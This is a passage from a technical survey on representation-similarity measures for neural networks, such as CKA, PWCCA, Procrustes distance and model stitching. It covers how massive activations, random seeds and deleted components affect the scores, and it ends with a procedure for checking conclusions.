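Changing how similar the representations are and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than a correlation. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, Stap (2025) first measured similarity from the vectors that the encoder passes to the decoder, and found that languages with more similar representations gained more from multilingual training. He then added a training penalty that made the representations of different source languages more alike, and translation improved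 substantially for languages with little training data. This suggests that greater similarity can help transfer, although the penalty also gave the model direct information about which sentences were translations of each other.

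## Checking whether a conclusion depends on the measure

In the dispute over multilingual BERT, changing either the similarity measure or the sentence vector reversed the result. Any finding that rests on one measure could also depend on that choice. Researchers can check for this by changing a model in ways whose effects they know and seeing how each measure's score changes, or by repeating the analysis with measures that weight the activations differently.

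### Seeds, layers and deleted components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged measures by whether their scores respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and don't respond to other changes (specificity). They tested PWCCA, linear CKA and orthogonal Procrustes distance on BERT, using sentences from MNLI.

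To compute the Procrustes distance, they center both activation matrices and divide each by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. They then look for the rotation or reflection Q that brings X closest to Y:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = 2 − 2S

Here S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The squared distance d² is 0 for two matrices that differ only by a rotation, and at most 2. For networks A and C from the earlier examples, the only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 400. Scaling divides it by 500, so S is 0.8 and d² is 0.4. As a similarity score, S falls between PWCCA (0.67) and linear CKA (0.94).

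The specificity test used pairs of BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. Ding and colleagues measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both models, and averaged the distances over five pairs. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. Under CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance fell between the two, with layer 7 closer to the other model's layer 7 than to a layer of its own model only when that layer was four or five layers away.

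To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two seeds. They also trained a probing classifier for sentiment on the remaining components. Its accuracy on BERT's full last layer was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

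| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probing accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

BERT's last layer has 768 components, so CKA treated the change as smaller than a change of seed until only about 23 were left. The formulas explain why. If λᵢ is the variance along component i and only the top k components remain, the similarity to the original layer is

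CKA = √( Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² )

S = √( Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ )

With the variances of 400, 90, 8 and 2 used earlier, deleting all but the first component lowers S to 0.89 but CKA only to 0.975. CKA squares the variances, so the small components barely affect it.

### Why PWCCA can still match layers

PWCCA failed the specificity test, but in the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues it identified the corresponding Transformer sublayer 87% to 96% of the time. These results are compatible because the tests compare different pairs of layers. Layer matching compares a layer of model A only with layers of model B, so a difference in seed affects every candidate. Ding and colleagues compared a pair of layers from two models with pairs from the same model, so the difference in seed affected only the cross-model pair.

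Suppose the PWCCA distance from A's layer 7 is 0.50 to B's layer 7, 0.55 to B's layers 6 and 8, and at most 0.40 to any layer of A. PWCCA then passes the layer-matching test, because B's layer 7 is the closest layer in B, but fails the specificity test, because every layer of A is closer still.

Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise mainly to unimportant components, and that these components can carry over from layer to layer within a network. In a Transformer, the residual stream would help preserve them. PWCCA may give these components too much weight.

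The earlier finding that training objectives matter more than seeds relies on PWCCA but avoids this problem, because both of the differences it compares are between separately trained models. A claim that two models differ from each other more than two layers of the same model do would be much less secure.

It is also not obvious that a good measure should ignore differences caused by the random seed. Two models that differ only in their seed can behave differently on unusual inputs, and a measure that scored them as identical would not show this.

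### Does the score follow the model's behavior?

Ding and colleagues therefore also tested the measures against behavior. They collected representations that differed in seed, layer or the number of deleted components, and used the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. They then checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the representations have the same order when ranked by distance from the reference as when ranked by difference in accuracy.

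| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | QNLI, with a probing classifier | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | SST-2, with a probing classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | SST-2, with a probing classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
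| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

CKA did best when layers varied and PWCCA did best when components were missing, as the simpler tests would suggest. Procrustes distance came first only once but never came last. It leads only slightly on average, so these results support calling it a safe choice more than calling it the best.

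HANS tests whether a model wrongly assumes that one sentence follows from another because they share words, as with "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge". The 100 BERT models in this test differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference using only ordinary MNLI sentences. A measure that responds to the seed can therefore be reflecting a real difference in behavior.

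The best measure also depended on the layer. Of the three measures, CKA correlated most strongly with HANS accuracy in layers 6 and 7, at 0.64 and 0.66. In the last layer, its correlation fell to 0.19, while PWCCA's stayed at 0.57. No measure predicted behavior well on the antonym and number tests.

### Moving points without changing behavior

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the opposite problem, in which CKA changes a great deal and behavior doesn't. They start with a centered activation matrix X, leave a subset S of the examples in place, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered matrix approaches

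[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] · √PR

Here ρ is the share of examples in S, and the second factor compares the squared length of S's average vector with the average squared length of all the vectors. PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions carry the variance. It is 1 if one direction carries all the variance and p if p directions share it equally. For network A it is 500²/170,000, or about 1.5.

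The formula also covers a single outlier, because moving one example away from the rest has the same effect after centering as moving the rest away from it. For 10,000 examples with a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier whose original vector had average length, the limit is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 examples haven't moved relative to one another. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

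Davari and colleagues confirmed this on an image network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved some of the images' representations in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could classify both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA sharply, but only when it moved very far. In a test with artificial data, RBF CKA fell as well, except with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance.

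They then trained the network to produce heatmaps of their choice while keeping its outputs close to the originals. With linear CKA, they could make all layers look similar or all layers look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They also produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin. In the network whose layers looked similar, training had moved the representations of a group of images from one class far from the rest, much as in the theorem.

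These experiments show that a CKA heatmap doesn't determine how a network behaves, but not that ordinary training produces such misleading heatmaps. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that these transformations may never arise in many applications. All their experiments used image models.

### How a few neurons can decide the score

Transformers develop massive activations without being trained to. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly all the language models it examined, the first token has massive activations in the intermediate layers, whatever the token is. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. Periods and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way.

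Linear CKA weights the overlap between two components by the product of their variances. If a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated neurons, 4,095 with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of s², and another layer has the same variances, then the last neuron's share of the total weight is s⁴/(s⁴ + 4,095).

| Standard deviation of the large neuron | Share of the variance | Share of the weight in linear CKA |
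|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 38% | 99.9% |

At s = 20, two models whose large neurons respond to the same tokens would have a CKA of about 0.975 even if they had nothing else in common. If the large neurons differed and the other 4,095 matched perfectly, CKA would be about 0.025. Procrustes similarity gives the large neuron 8.9% of the weight, and PWCCA gives it 0.5%. The neurons in real layers are correlated, so the rest of the layer also has some large components, and a single neuron has to be more extreme to dominate.

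Many real layers are that extreme. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) measured participation ratios of 1.4 in the final layer of GPT-2 small and 1.02 in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In that Qwen layer, one component carries at least 99% of the variance and would get more than 99.9% of the weight in linear CKA. SVCCA with a 99% cutoff would keep only this component, so its score would be a single correlation.

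Other models spread their variance much more evenly. The participation ratio was 113 in the final layer of Pythia-70M. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. CKA between two such models could be low simply because only one has massive activations.

A direction with high variance doesn't necessarily have much effect on the model's predictions. Quemy shifted GPT-2's final representations by the same distance along different directions and measured the change in its predictions with KL divergence. The average divergence was 0.12 for the eight directions of highest variance, 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for directions selected for their effect on predictions.

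Quemy also reduced GPT-2's final layer to the 32 principal components that carry 99% of its variance, the usual SVCCA cutoff. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 29 to 269. The cutoff can therefore discard most of what GPT-2 needs to predict the next token.

### A CKA of 0.99 between very different models

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LastOPD* while training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B. Before training, the two models' middle layers already had a linear CKA of up to 0.99 on mathematical text. But the small model solved 24.5% of the competition problems in MATH-500, and the large one 82.9%.

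A few neurons were responsible for much of the similarity. The largest neuron's average activation was 47 times that of the median neuron in the small model and 57 times in the large one. To measure their effect, Yang and colleagues removed the top 1% of neurons from each model (20 of 2,048 and 25 of 2,560).

With all neurons included, CKA matched the small model's first 15 layers to layer 6 of the large model. Removing the large neurons brought the best matches closer to the same relative depth, although many of the large model's layers still matched none in the small one. Without these neurons, the cosine similarity between the models' vectors after a fitted projection fell from 0.88 to 0.29.

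Yang and colleagues also trained the small model to bring its vectors closer to the large model's at every layer. Its accuracy in mathematics rose to 46% within ten steps and then fell to 11%, while the cosine similarity it was trained to increase kept rising.

Removing the large neurons did not make CKA a reliable guide to performance. With those neurons left out, one trained version had a last-layer CKA of 0.570 with the large model and solved 53.4% of problems, while another had a lower CKA of 0.546 but solved 59.0%. Leaving the same neurons out of the training target didn't prevent the collapse either.

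### Should researchers remove large activations?

Removing dominant neurons from the analysis can reveal similarities and differences that they hide. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five neurons dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. After they removed one neuron from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities between tokens explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. Such neurons also affect RSA based on cosine similarity, including the earlier comparison of BERT before and after fine-tuning.

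Timkey and van Schijndel then set individual neurons to zero and measured how the models' predictions changed. The neurons that dominated cosine similarity did not have a correspondingly large effect.

Other evidence suggests that some large neurons do matter. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling one of them throughout RoBERTa, by setting 24 parameters to zero, increased the model's loss almost fourfold. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces large neurons in the last layer to a tendency to predict frequent words by default.

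The methods differ enough for these results to be compatible. Disabling a neuron in every layer is a larger intervention than disabling it in one. A neuron can also matter because of its average value, which CKA removes by centering the data. When Quemy removed the variation along GPT-2's two largest directions but kept their averages, the predictions did not get worse.

Researchers can remove the first token of every text, remove the highest-variance neurons, or standardize each neuron by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardizing keeps every neuron but gives noisy, low-variance ones more influence. Removing neurons and standardizing them both depend on the neuron axes, so the scores are no longer invariant to rotation. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the five highest-variance neurons before comparing GPT-2's representations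 of clean and corrupted text, and used CKA alongside several other measures.

The first token alone can be enough to mislead. In preliminary tests for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaging over all tokens gave nearly any two words a cosine similarity of about 1 in next-word models. Leaving out the first token solved this problem. But the study's comparison of Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5's encoder still gave opposite results under different measures:

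| Middle layers | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.01–0.02 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The study attributes the trained models' low CKA and Procrustes scores to large activations. Sample size probably also contributes to the gap between the trained and untrained models. The study compared at most 48 words, and by the formula given earlier, unrelated layers of these widths with evenly spread variance would have a plain CKA of about 0.94. The untrained models' high CKA is therefore not good evidence of similarity.

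### Twenty-four measures on six tests

A broader comparison by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, covers 24 measures. The language part uses BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, a next-word model, all fine-tuned to classify text from SST-2 or MNLI. Most of the tests compare last-layer representations:

1. **Accuracy:** Do less similar models differ more in accuracy?
2. **Outputs:** Do less similar models give more different predictions?
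3. **Random labels:** Can the measure separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or fully random ones?
4. **Shortcuts:** Can it separate models according to how reliably an artificial clue gave away the label during training?
5. **Augmentation:** Can it separate models trained on differently altered text?
6. **Layers:** Within one model, are layers less similar when they are further apart?

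Linear CKA had the best median rank for language models. Procrustes distance came seventh, SVCCA eighth and PWCCA 17th. But CKA ranked only eighth for image models and 11th for networks that process graphs, and the ranks of most measures varied widely from test to test.

The table shows results for BERT on SST-2, using the classifier token. The scores for tests 1, 2 and 6 are rank correlations. The other scores show how well a measure separates the groups of models, where 1 means perfect separation.

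| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
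| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbors | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

No measure does best on every test. PWCCA orders the layers of a single model perfectly but does worst in this table on the tests that compare models, which is consistent with its difficulty with random seeds. Aligned cosine similarity is almost perfect at detecting random labels but mediocre at detecting augmentation. CKA ranks first overall because it does fairly well on many tests.

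Small choices in preparing the data can matter as much as the choice of measure. On the random-label test, Procrustes distance scored 0.86 without scaling and 0.49 when the matrices were first scaled to the same size. Random labels may therefore change the overall size of BERT's activations, a difference that scaling removes.

The accuracy test is hard to interpret because its models differ only in seed and may have very similar accuracies. Results for the last layer of fine-tuned classifiers also may not apply to the middle layers of pretrained models, where massive activations are common.

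### Joining two models

Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one model can use another's representations. Researchers connect the lower layers of model A to the upper layers of model B with a small trainable layer, usually a linear one. They freeze both models, train only the connecting layer on B's task, and compare the combined model's performance with B's. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues that stitching and similarity scores can lead to different conclusions, and recommends a connecting layer too simple to improve the model by itself. The hybrids of RWKV and Pythia described earlier apply the same idea to language models.

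A linear connecting layer, like the linear maps between late layers described earlier, can work even when CKA is low. Restricting the layer to a rotation would make the test closer to Procrustes distance.

Successful stitching doesn't prove that the two layers represent the same things. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched small image networks together and got high accuracy even between layers that were far apart, as long as the layer from A came later in its network than the receiving layer did in B. They suspect that the connecting layer produced different representations that happened to lead to the right answers.

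One safeguard is to fit a second connecting layer by least squares to reproduce B's activations, without training it on the task. If only the task-trained layer works, it may be exploiting B's upper layers instead of translating A's representation. Csiszárik and colleagues used both kinds of connection between image networks. Stitching from an untrained copy of A shows how much the connecting layer can achieve without a useful representation.

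A match between representations may also have no effect on what a model writes. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* trained small networks to convert one model's middle-layer vectors into another's. For three pairs of next-word models, the converted vector identified the right question out of 20 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The study then inserted converted vectors into the second model as it generated text. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 23% of outputs matched the right question, compared with none when the inserted vector came from another question. For the two pairs that ended in Mistral-7B, no outputs matched, though with 30 attempts per pair, the study could have missed a small effect.

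### Are the measures simply answering different questions?

Disagreement between measures can be a problem even when both results are correct. Each measure quantifies something different. For example, two language models' representations of a set of sentences can be more similar in their broad layout than in their small neighborhoods.

This reply is mathematically correct, but it only helps researchers who state their conclusions equally precisely. A high CKA implies that the highest-variance directions of the layers match, but not that the models process text similarly. A different result from a second measure is evidence against that broader claim.

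Some disagreements between measures also have causes unrelated to similarity, such as a small sample or a massive activation on the first token. If removing the first token changes which models look alike, that token mostly determined the original result.

Researchers can also test claims about what a score is good for. If they use CKA to find out whether fine-tuning has removed useful information, the score should change when they delete such information. Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that it may not change for BERT's last layer. Their results and those in *ReSi* also show that a measure can pass such a test for one purpose and fail it for another.

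### A procedure for checking a conclusion

1. **State the conclusion as a comparison.** "Fine-tuning changes layer 20 more than layer 5" can hold or fail under each measure. "The models are similar" can't, because the measures have different scales.
2. **Choose measures that weight variance differently.** A good set is debiased linear CKA, Procrustes distance, mutual nearest-neighbor overlap and either SVCCA or PWCCA. Linear CKA and RSA with straight-line distances are too closely related to count as independent checks.
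3. **Use the same baselines for every measure.** The earlier checklist describes them. Don't compare pairs of layers within one model with pairs from two models unless the result also holds without PWCCA.
4. **Look for dominant neurons and tokens.** Compute the participation ratio and the share of variance in the first component. Then repeat the analysis without first tokens, without the 1% of tokens with the longest vectors, and without the 1% of neurons with the highest variance. Try standardized neurons as well.
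5. **Delete small components.** Remove principal components from the bottom up until each score has changed as much as it does between seeds. At that point, measure probing accuracy, or run the rest of the model on the reduced representation. If performance has already collapsed, a high score can't show that the models share what they need for the task.
6. **Check function directly.** Stitch the models together, or exchange the relevant layers between two versions of the same model. Include an untrained model as a baseline.

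If the measures agree on the direction of the comparison after these checks, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure. The sizes of the scores needn't agree. When the measures disagree, the pattern can suggest what to check next:

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| CKA is high, but neighbor overlap and PWCCA are low | A few neurons or tokens dominate both models | Remove them and recompute CKA |
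| CKA is low, but PWCCA is high | The models share low-variance directions, or only one has massive activations | Standardize the neurons, then stitch with a linear layer |
| Neighbor overlap is high, but CKA is low | The same examples are close together, but the distances differ | Vary the number of neighbors |
| CKA is high between seeds, but PWCCA is low | The seeds differ mainly in low-variance directions | Delete small components and test behavior |
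| All scores are high, but stitching fails | The models may share directions that the upper layers don't use | Test which directions affect predictions |

Researchers should report every measure they computed, including those that contradict the main result, and say which ones they chose before seeing the scores. If the measures still disagree, researchers should state in the conclusion which measure they used and what it responds to. For example, they could write that the two models' high-variance directions became more alike during training but their nearest neighbors did not. Averaging the scores would hide this difference, and the average would have no clear meaning.
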